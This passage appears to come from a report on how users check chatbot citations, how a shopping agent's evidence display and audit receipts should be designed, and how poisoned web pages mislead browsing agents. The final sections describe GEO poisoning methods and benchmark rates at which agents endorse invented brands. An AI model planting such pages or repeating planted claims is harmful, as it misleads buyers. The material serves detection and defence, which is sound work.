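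Trust was lower for the answers people checked. This is only a correlation, and doubt may have prompted the checking instead of resulting from it.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports similarly low rates among 12 undergraduates who used nine chatbots. The students were asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, but they hovered over or clicked references less than 25 per cent of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking, though 12 students are too few to rank the platforms. The students were mostly satisfied with answers they had not checked.

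People describe their own habits more favourably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, in which about 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both results can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify sometimes. The most common method in the survey was to look for more information online, which a count of citation clicks would miss.

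*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) avoided that problem by using a browser extension to record every page people visited. Its 199 participants answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer. A source panel may therefore help only the people who already check.

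### Passages, explanations and confidence labels

For people who do check, the form of the evidence matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third group saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

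The groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 81 to 86 per cent, but they made different mistakes. The published averages are enough to estimate how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. If *r* is the share of right answers accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then:

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. The group with explanations accepted 86.5 per cent of all answers and judged 80.8 per cent correctly, so *w* is about 60 per cent.

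| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

The explanations were persuasive whether or not the answer was right. The test was severe because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including wrong ones. Passages worked well for simple facts, but people seemed to do better with the whole article for lists and summaries.

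*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes a similar pattern in a 2025 question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they had sources, or when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while explanations make an answer feel complete. This is a reason to show both of the heater's conflicting noise figures instead of a single sentence that hides the conflict.

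A different weakness of confidence labels is that they can sway people even when they are assigned arbitrarily. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had a confidence rating, source icons or both, and the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made almost the same difference to the ratings.

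These effects were small, and the differences between types of label disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. But trust fell more after a wrong answer with high confidence than it rose after a right answer with low confidence.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would give that user a reason not to check it again.

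### Why the results differ

At first sight, these results conflict. Sources raised trust in two experiments, reduced reliance on wrong answers in another, and made little difference in the experiment with screenshots. The tasks and measures explain much of this:

| Study | What people did | Could they inspect the sources? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rated answers to their own questions | They could see the address | Trust |
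| Li and Aral | Rated answers to set questions | Yes | Trust |
| Warren and colleagues | Rated one screenshot | No | Perceived accuracy and trust |
| Irons and colleagues | Marked answers right or wrong | One group had the whole article, one had three passages, and one had only a model's explanation | Acceptance and accuracy |

A source can raise average trust while also helping people who open it find errors. An average trust rating would measure only the first effect. Participants in the screenshot experiment could not benefit from opening a source, so the results show how people react to source icons but not how well they use sources to check for errors.

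Irons and colleagues told people to check the answers and excluded those who repeatedly failed to open the evidence. Their results therefore show which evidence works best for someone who is checking, but not whether an ordinary shopper would look at it.

The conflict over bad citations is harder to explain. Random citations lowered trust in the smaller experiment, while one bad link had no detectable effect in the larger one. A list of irrelevant addresses is easier to notice than one bad link, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Participants checked only about a tenth of the answers, so if noticing caused the whole average fall of 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have fallen by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only slightly below the score for no citations. Chance differences between the two groups of participants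 may explain part of the fall.

### Three layers for the heater

Since most people open nothing, the most useful evidence has to appear beside the recommendation. The first layer for the heater is one line with a button:

> A test measured 42 decibels; the maker claims 36. Price on 3 December at 10:14: 79 euros. *Show sources*

The line shows the noise figures because noise matters in a bedroom and two sources disagree. The time is 09:14 UTC converted to German time. The line also includes the date because "today" would be wrong if the user returned a week later. It leaves out phrases such as "5 sources checked", which might reassure her without giving her anything to evaluate.

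The harness should build this line from the receipt using a fixed rule. It could look first for a failed safety check, then for a contradiction, then for an expired source. If the model wrote the line freely, it might produce the kind of persuasive explanation that led people to accept wrong answers.

The button opens the second layer, a short panel directly below the recommendation. The passages are invented.

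| Point | Page and its role | What the page contains | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Retailer's page: settles the price | "Price: 79.00 EUR" | Read 3 December 2026, 10:14 |
| Noise | Independent test: settles the noise level | "Noise at full power: 42 dB" | Measured January 2025, almost two years ago |
| Noise | Maker's page: disagrees with the test | "Noise at full power: 36 dB" | Read 3 December 2026 |
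| Recalls | Regulator's register: settles whether it lists a recall | "No recalls found" | Read 3 December 2026 |
| Use at night | Forum thread: supplies opinion | "I leave mine on while I sleep" | Read 3 December 2026 |
| Left out | Maker's press release: not used | Praises the heater's quietness, but the maker sells it | Read 3 December 2026 |

A note below the table reads, "We don't know the size of your room." The panel omits the power rating, on which the maker and the test agree. Each page name links to the source.

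The panel quotes passages because quotations balanced speed and error detection reasonably well in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, aged 16 to 29, also preferred quotations and dropdown panels to links and pop-ups, though their preferences may not reflect what helps them most.

Only one exclusion fits in a short panel, so it should be the one most likely to affect the decision. The first choice should be a failed check that no other page made up for, and the second a page that disputes an important claim. For the heater, the press release matters most because the user may find its praise elsewhere and wonder why the agent ignored it.

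This is a limited exception to the rule that only auditors see why individual pages were excluded. It reveals that the agent treats makers' praise of their own products as unreliable, which any maker could guess, but it doesn't reveal how the agent detects that praise.

The third layer is the user's full receipt, which contains every claim, passage and fetch record. She can download it to support a complaint or give it to someone else to examine. The other exclusions appear only as totals.

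Each layer gives the user more to check but takes more time. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking five claims would take almost three minutes with passages and almost four with whole articles. Few people would spend that long on every purchase, but someone who sleeps badly might spend 33 seconds checking the claim about noise against its passage.

### Permanent and conditional warnings

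A permanent warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", is easy to add but contains no information about this particular heater. Blanchard and colleagues review a trial in which such a warning did not change whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They also review a 400-person experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which disclaimers and highlighting sometimes reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

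Specific warnings look more promising. In another study in the review, people given a description of where the AI tended to fail found more errors across three kinds of task. For the heater, a specific warning might be "Check that this price is for the 1,500-watt model."

A conditional warning appears only when a check fails. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations have a serious problem. If the checks catch 80 per cent of these and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound recommendations, the results are:

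| | Permanent warning | Conditional warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 100 | 17 |
| Warnings on recommendations with a problem | 10 | 8 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 10% | 47% |
| Problems without a warning | 0 | 2 |

The conditional warning deserves more attention, but a user may take its absence as proof that nothing is wrong. The display should therefore state what the agent checked, as in "No recall listed on 3 December", instead of a general tick or the word "verified".

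Failed page loads, expired prices and missing passages are better triggers for warnings than rejections by automatic support checkers, because fixed rules can detect them. In the tests described earlier, the checkers rejected many good citations. If a checker wrongly rejected 30 per cent of good citations and its errors were independent, an answer with five good citations would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one false warning.

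Frequent false alarms can cause warning fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure it, and the short-term evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Li and Aral, people with reference links spent longer than others on the first three questions, but the difference later shrank. Ding and colleagues found no clear change in checking over ten questions.

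A warning can also make people dismiss an answer without looking at it more closely. Li and Aral coloured uncertain statements orange and, in some answers, better-supported statements green. People who saw this highlighting trusted the answers less, by 0.16 points, and spent five seconds less on each answer than people who saw no highlighting. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, but they did not test green highlighting alone.

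The agent should probably have a short general notice in its help pages and show a specific warning beside a recommendation when a check fails. If the recall register P3 had not loaded, the warning could read, "We could not check for recalls because the register did not load." The agent should then require the user's confirmation before buying the heater, because a warning in a panel would be too easy to miss.

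### Touchscreens, screen readers and speech

Seven of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined show extra source information when the user hovers over a reference. Touchscreens generally have no equivalent of hovering, and people who navigate by keyboard may not be able to trigger it. A labelled button that works by touch, mouse and keyboard avoids both problems.

A screen reader, which reads a page aloud for blind users, may announce a citation as just "link, 2". If the link text is "Retailer's price page", the listener knows where the link goes. The screen reader should also announce whether the button's panel is open, and the table's headings need proper labels so that a listener can tell which date belongs to which page. Warnings need words as well as colours, since many colour-blind people cannot easily distinguish orange from green.

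A voice assistant cannot rely on a panel, because its user may have no screen. It has to speak the first layer and offer the rest:

> "The heater cost 79 euros at 10:14 this morning. A test found it louder than the maker claims. I can read you the sources or send them to your phone."

This takes about 12 seconds at normal speaking speed. Reading the whole panel aloud would take closer to a minute, and the listener could not skip to the row she wanted. The assistant should let her ask about one point, such as the noise, and should always warn her aloud about a failed check before a purchase.

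A neutral tone seems the safer choice for evidence and warnings. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the chatbot was wrong. They tested text chatbots, so the effect of a warm speaking voice is uncertain.

### Testing a display

A good display helps users reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones. Reported trust is a poor measure of whether it does. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people both trusted the AI's answers most and accepted the most wrong answers when they saw explanations. Satisfaction can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing cars in which people preferred AI search even when it led to less accurate decisions.

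An operator could give each participant ten shopping recommendations, one of them wrong. The errors should resemble real ones, such as the price of a smaller model, an expired offer, a missed recall or a claim that the cited page contradicts. The operator would randomly assign each participant to see the recommendations alone, with ordinary links, or in the layered design. Participants would then decide whether to buy, without being told to check the sources.

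The main results are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accept. The operator should also record whether people opened the evidence and whether they identified the error, because someone can reject a recommendation without finding what was wrong with it. The results must include people who open none of the evidence, since they will be a large share of real users.

The number of participants needed depends on how large a difference the operator wants to detect. If each participant sees one wrong recommendation, about 30 people per display would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 26 versus 60 per cent. Distinguishing 26 from 19 per cent would take about 550 people per display.

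The operator also has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. If the acceptance rates from the wildlife experiment applied to 100 recommendations with ten errors, the results would be:

| Evidence shown | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 8 | 3 |
| Three passages | 14 | 2 |
| Model's explanation | 2 | 6 |

If accepting a wrong recommendation were only as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation would be the best display, because it leads to the fewest mistakes in total. The whole article becomes better once accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about twice as bad, and passages become better still at about nine times as bad. A user who rejects a good heater has to search a little longer, while buying one with a missed recall could cause a fire in her bedroom.

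## Auditing one recommendation from its receipt

Even with a good display, some users will accept bad advice. Suppose the heater's buyer complains to the operator on 8 January 2027 that it keeps her awake. An auditor has to find out whether the advice was poor when the agent gave it and, if so, where the agent went wrong. The operator still has the full receipt and the five snapshots, which it will delete on 3 March.

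### The procedure, applied to the heater

The auditor first confirms that the record is complete. After checking the signature and the log entry, she counts 30 decision entries for the 30 search results and nine fetch records for the nine attempts to load a page. She compares the number of fetch records with a count from outside the receipt, such as the operator's network log, because a page that the harness never recorded would leave no gap in the receipt. She also looks for factual statements in the answer that have no claim record.

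She then works out which claims the recommendation depends on. A recall or too much noise would have ruled the heater out, so she checks C3 (recalls) and C4 (noise) first and the power rating last.

For each claim, she opens the snapshot, finds the quoted passage and reads the text around it. P4 lists the right model at 42 decibels at full power. She also confirms two problems already visible in the support labels. The claim "never been recalled" is stronger than the register (P3) supports, and the claim about owners cites P4 instead of the forum thread (P5).

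Next, she compares each snapshot with the live page, using the same country and language settings as the agent:

| Snapshot | Live page | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Supports it | The page still supports the claim |
| Supports the claim | Does not | The page changed after the agent read it |
| Does not | Supports it | The agent had no support from this page at the time |
| Does not | Does not | The page supported the claim at neither time |

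If P2 now lists a price of 89 euros, the second row applies and the agent made no error. An auditor with only the live page would have blamed the agent.

Finally, she checks the exclusions for a pattern. The three pages that the agent read and rejected all promote heaters, so it did not discard criticism there. She learns more from the 21 unopened results, three of which compare heaters by noise. The fetch times show that the agent opened P5 first. Every page it loaded afterwards mentions the heater praised in that thread.

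She can now classify the faults:

| Fault | How to recognise it | Heater example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model never received the evidence it needed | The agent opened none of the three noise comparisons |
| Reading | The model received the evidence but misstated it | "No recalls found" became "never been recalled" |
| Reasoning | The facts are right but the conclusion does not follow | The agent recommended a 42-decibel heater for a bedroom without considering whether that was too loud |
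| Recording | The receipt or citation misdescribes what happened | The answer cites P4 for a statement from P5 |

With better reasoning, the agent could have warned about the noise, but it would have had to open more pages to find a quieter heater. The operator therefore needs to fix both the search and the reasoning.

### LEDGER's path from claim to evidence

An auditor can trace five claims by hand, but a long agent session may contain hundreds of steps. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that arranges such a session into three layers:

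| Layer | Contents | How the software builds it | Heater equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls and results | Fixed rules parse the transcript | The request for P4 and the text that came back |
| Evidence Nodes | Related records grouped into one action, or an object such as a file | A language model interprets the records | "Read the noise test" |
| Workflow Nodes | Actions grouped into phases, such as planning, checking or making a claim | A language model interprets the records | "Check the noise" |

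The model also adds labelled links between the nodes, such as "uses", "supports" and "checked_by". A reviewer starts at a claim, follows a "supports" link to the evidence, and opens the original record.

Only the bottom layer comes from fixed rules. If a "supports" link is wrong, the agent may have made an unsupported claim, or the tracing model may have misunderstood a sound one. LEDGER logs the tracing model's calls so that a reviewer can tell which happened. *Soei* (2026), a design for tracing software-engineering agents, goes further by attaching a confidence level, the inference method's version and the supporting events to every inferred link. A receipt with inferred links should include these details too.

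The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies with the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. A reviewer could trace the final report back through the repair to that failure. In the other, the agent added a function to a Python library and reported one passing test run. The graph separated the tests of the original function from the test of a later fix. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the inferred links are correct, or whether reviewers find more errors with LEDGER than with an ordinary log.

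### ProvenAI and removal tests

The auditor suspects that P5 determined the choice of heater. To find out, she needs a removal test, which means rerunning the agent without P5.

Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, combines this removal test with checks of answers and citations. On 7,405 questions, its small model answered 53.53 per cent correctly, with an average citation fidelity of 71.55 per cent. Fidelity measures how well the cited documents' titles match the benchmark's list of correct titles, so it does not test whether a passage supports a claim.

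Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, the wrong answers must have had an average fidelity of at least (0.7155 − 0.5353) / (1 − 0.5353) = 0.39. The model therefore often cited correct documents alongside answers that the grader rejected. In some of these cases the model probably misread the documents or reasoned badly from them, but the grader used simple text matching and may have rejected some good answers.

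The removal results come only from the film-makers question described in the first section, where seven uncited documents moved the answer and one of the two cited documents had comparatively little effect. ProvenAI gives each document one of four labels:

| | Removal changes the output | Removal has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

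The cutoff for influence is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents count as influential, however small their effects. A "low influence" label doesn't mean that a document had no effect, because removing it could change the model's probabilities without changing the words it produces. The term "hallucinated citation" is misleading because a document with little influence may fully support the claim.

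A page can matter to a browsing agent's answer because it shapes the agent's next search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name into its next search and found the answer. An auditor who looked only for passages that supported the answer would have dismissed that one.

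The researchers deleted one document at a time and replayed the agent's run from that step, which gave 23,322 observations. How much a document helped a model that read it alone had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much the agent needed it. They classed 37 per cent of documents as helpful to the agent. That figure may be too high, because random changes between runs could explain some of the apparent help. The researchers describe no reruns with every document kept, and answers improved very slightly on average after a deletion.

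### Replaying the heater run without P5

To test P5, the auditor replays the run from the point where the agent opened the thread. She uses the recorded model version, instructions and settings. The agent may now open pages that it skipped in December, so she saves a copy of each one and supplies the same copies to every run. The invented results are:

| | Chose this heater | Chose another |
|---|---|---|
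| 20 runs with P5 | 18 | 2 |
| 20 runs without P5 | 7 | 13 |

The share falls from 90 to 35 per cent, so the uncited forum thread mattered. If P5 had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in about 8 of 10,000 such tests. The size of the effect is less certain, and the true difference could plausibly be from 25 to 73 percentage points.

Without P5, the agent still chose the heater 35 per cent of the time, so a single rerun would have missed the effect about one time in three. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use four reruns. If the original answer matches the one an item points to, they count the item as influential when at most one rerun gives that answer and non-influential when at least three do. They leave it unscored when two do. At a true rate of 35 per cent, this rule would label P5 influential 56 per cent of the time and non-influential 13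 per cent, and leave it unscored 31 per cent.

Removing a page also shortens the model's input, which could itself change the answer. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, controls for such side effects by comparing repeated runs on intact evidence with runs on scrambled evidence of the same length and format. For the heater, the auditor could replace P5 with an irrelevant forum thread of the same length.

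She adds the result to the receipt as a new entry:

```json
{
  "source": "P5",
  "measured_influence": {
    "computed": {
      "chosen_with_source": "18 of 20",
      "chosen_without_source": "7 of 20",
      "model": "example-model-2026-11",
      "tested_on": "2027-01-12"
    }
  }
}
```

Asking the model whether P5 affected its choice is a poor substitute for this test. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models whether their answers depended on a user's suggestion, then checked by removing the suggestion. The models scored 0.50 to 0.66 on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to influential and non-influential suggestions. Guessing would score 0.50. Training four small open models on the results of removal tests raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. Those tests mostly used short factual questions, so the gain may not carry over to a choice among heaters.

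### Model updates and interchangeable sources

If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the auditor can only test its replacement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that influence depends on both the agent and the document, since two models may react differently to the same text. If the new model chose the heater in only 9 of 20 runs with all the pages, those runs would be poor evidence of what happened in December. Operators should therefore run replays soon after a complaint and record which model they used.

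Removal tests also miss sources that can replace one another, such as P1 and P4, which both give the heater's power. The auditor has to remove both pages at once to see their effect. Such overlap is common because pages that answer the same query tend to repeat one another, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit between such pages. The calculation adds the pages in every possible order and averages what each page contributes when added. Whichever of P1 and P4 comes first contributes the whole power claim, and the other adds nothing. Each page therefore scores 0.5, whereas removing them one at a time would give both a score of 0.

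The drawback is that eight pages have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reduces the work by having a model score how well each source supports each point in the answer. This uses less than 6 per cent of the tokens the full calculation needs. But the method is designed to pay publishers fairly, and its scores measure support, so they could not show that P5 had swayed the choice of heater.

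Changing a fact is often more informative than removing a page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have answered from memory. Across six small models, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of testable claims, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

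The auditor could change 42 decibels to 47 in the stored copy of P4. If the new answer gives 47, the model took the figure from the page. She must change the number everywhere it appears, including headings, because Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims from memory was about twice as high when they left the original values in passage titles. The change should also be small. With one model, that share was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by more than a century.

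They also report that an automatic support checker could not distinguish claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They argue that no support check can, because a model answering from memory cites a page that agrees with its answer. This argument is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment does not demonstrate it. After the substitution, the cited pages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good checker should have rejected those claims.

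### The cost of replays

The number of runs depends on how much the auditor wants to learn. Suppose each run costs 10 cents:

| Test, with 20 runs per condition | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P5 only | 40 | 4 euros |
| Remove each of the eight loaded pages in turn | 180 | 18 euros |
| Try every combination of the eight pages | 5,120 | 512 euros |

Testing every page also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, eight independent tests have a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. For an ordinary complaint, the auditor should test only the page she already has reason to suspect.

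### How many receipts to check

To look for faults across many recommendations, the auditor can take a random sample of their receipts. If a share *p* of receipts is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty receipt in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one when 2 per cent are faulty, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3, so she needs 149 receipts.

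| Share of faulty receipts | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sample sizes hold for any large collection, whether it contains 100,000 receipts or ten million. Financial auditors use the same reasoning. HUD (2011), an audit guide from the US housing department, sets a sample of 48 items for a tolerable error rate of 5 per cent and 23 items for 10 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence and with no errors expected. The formula gives 45 and 22 for the same rates.

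A sample with no faults does not prove that every receipt is sound. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an accountants' guide, gives an upper limit of 2.0 per cent on the fault rate when a sample of 150 items has no faults. The limit rises to 3.2 per cent with one fault and 4.2 per cent with two.

The calculation assumes the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she notices only 80 per cent of them, she needs 186 receipts instead of 149. She must also choose the receipts at random from the log rather than from complaints, because users are more likely to complain about faults they can notice, such as a noisy heater, than about those they can't, such as a missed recall. She needs 149 heater receipts to draw a conclusion about heaters alone.

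Irons and colleagues measured 33 seconds per judgement for passages. At that rate, checking five claims in each of 149 receipts would take almost seven hours. But once the auditor suspects a particular page, she can stop sampling and search every receipt for that page's address.

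## Finding poisoned sources and the recommendations they affected

A poisoned source is a page that someone wrote or altered to mislead the systems or people that rely on it. Unlike a genuine page that has gone out of date, it can carry a recent date and agree with several other pages, so an auditor needs other signs to recognise it. Once she knows a page is poisoned, she also has to find everyone who received advice based on it.

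### A fitness tracker that did not exist

In March 2026, China Central Television showed chatbots recommending a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, that an industry insider had invented. *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, on the Chinese news site 环球网, is the broadcaster's own account of the test. The insider bought a program that writes and posts promotional articles and entered false details about the tracker, such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program published two articles. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9, and it described the tracker's strengths using one of that morning's articles as its source.

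Over three days, the program published 11 more articles, made up of eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked for a health tracker without naming one, and two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 high in their recommendations.

The later result is more worrying. No genuine page mentioned the Apollo-9, so a question that named it could only lead to planted pages. A general question also leads to pages about real trackers, but the invented Apollo-9 still ranked highly.

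This was one product in a demonstration that the insider staged for the broadcaster, according to China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026). The broadcaster's text does not name the chatbots or list the sources behind the later recommendations. A receipt would have listed those sources. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said its Qwen model's core reasoning was unaffected. Alibaba's reply does little to show whether Qwen's recommendations were affected, because a model can reason normally from false pages.

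The insider used a form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting brands into AI answers. China Media Project reports three-month subscriptions costing from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan. In June, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the trade had continued under names such as "source management" (*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, 2026). An expert in that article distinguishes false material in a model's training data from false material the model finds while answering. A receipt can expose only material found while answering, because it doesn't record the training data.

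Planting false pages does not always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. Posts about an invented concept have no genuine pages to compete with, which may explain some of the difference.

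### FORGE

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured the problem without adding anything to the live web. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 real products in 15 categories. For each product, they saved ten pages from a live search, most of them in Chinese, and replaced the main brand in the top three with an invented one. They then gave the pages to 12 models and asked for five recommendations. The fooled rate is the share of answers that contain the invented brand, and 99 per cent of those answers recommended it.

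The rates ranged from 13.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8 per cent for Ministral-3R. They averaged 82 per cent for restaurants and 30 per cent for home appliances, the category closest to the heater. The rates were lower in categories where the models already recommended the same real brands.

One altered page can be enough to fool a model, but mainly if it ranks first in the results. Luo and Chen tested this on six open-weight models and three categories of digital products. When the altered page was the first result, it fooled two models in 27 per cent of cases and the other four in 2 to 11 per cent. When it was lower in the list, the average rate was only 1 to 4 per cent.

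Outsiders can write the first search result more often than any lower-ranked one. Luo and Chen sorted the pages into three classes by who can publish on them. Editorial pages need approval from a publisher or brand, commercial pages accept product listings from sellers, and user-written pages accept text from anyone with an account.

| Class of page | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Ranks 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
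| User-written | 52.4% | 25.3% | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Commercial | 28.4% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| Editorial | 19.1% | 20.9% | 26.2% | 20.0% |

The user-written shares are lower bounds because the researchers counted every unclassified site as commercial. If all the unclassified sites were user-written, the share at rank 1 would be 66.7 per cent.

None of the four defences they tested was good enough:

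| Defence | Effect on the invented brand | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points on average | More false recommendations |
| Keep only brands the model would name without search | Removed it in 95% of cases | Lost 68% of genuine recommendations |
| Keep only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removed it in 90% of cases | Lost 63% of genuine recommendations |
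| Put editorial pages first and user-written pages last | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | No genuine recommendations lost |

The warning about unfamiliar brands did the most harm to closed-source models, raising their rates by 24 points on average. Luo and Chen suggest that it made the models engage with a brand name they would otherwise have ignored. The four-page rule would work less well in practice than in this test, because only three pages were false and a manipulator could plant a fourth. Reordering may work better than the test indicates, because the researchers altered the top three pages whatever their class, so the defence sometimes moved an altered editorial page to the top.

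Search companies can also filter pages before a model receives them. DeepSeek said on 17 October 2026 that its new search service screens out GEO manipulation. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) points out that announcing a filter does not show that it can recognise every case of manipulation.

### Five states between a false page and a false recommendation

FORGE gives each model a fixed set of pages, but a browsing agent can doubt a page and search for something better. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a benchmark called HAE-GEO to follow that process. It defines five states, and a receipt can reveal most of them:

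| State | Definition in HAE-GEO | Where to look in the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A search result or loaded page from the attacker shows the agent the invented brand | Result lists, fetch records and snapshots |
| Adoption | Before the final answer, the agent treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim in its favour | The model's interim messages, which only a full trace contains |
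| Verification | The agent searches for independent evidence about the brand, then loads a new page that the attacker did not write | Queries, fetch times and the control field |
| Endorsement | The final answer presents the brand favourably | The answer and its claim records |
| Recovery | After exposure and adoption, the agent verifies the claim and does not endorse the brand | Interim messages, later fetches and the answer |

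Interim messages matter because an agent that adopted the brand and then dropped it can give the same answer as one that never considered it. For GPT-5.6-sol, the records contained no text between the tool calls and the answer, so Bi and colleagues could not measure its recovery. A receipt from a system that records no interim messages should mark adoption as unknown. An exclusion reason such as "contradicted by better evidence" suggests recovery, but it is only the model's own account.

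The benchmark mixes 770 poisoned pages with 72,039 ordinary ones. The same false claim appears as a bare assertion, within an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with apparent proof such as ratings and certificates. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions under an ordinary prompt and under a cautionary one. The table gives the percentage of exposed runs that ended in endorsement:

| Agent | Ordinary: assertion | Ordinary: guide | Ordinary: "proof" | Cautionary: assertion | Cautionary: guide | Cautionary: "proof" |
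|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 29.7 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
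| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7 | 59.3 | 69.4 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 to 65 exposed runs each, so a ten-point gap between two agents could be chance. The averages are more reliable: under the ordinary prompt, endorsement rose from 43 per cent for bare assertions to 51 per cent for claims with apparent proof. The cautionary prompt lowered these averages to 29 and 39 per cent, but also led to about two extra tool calls per question and slightly less useful answers.

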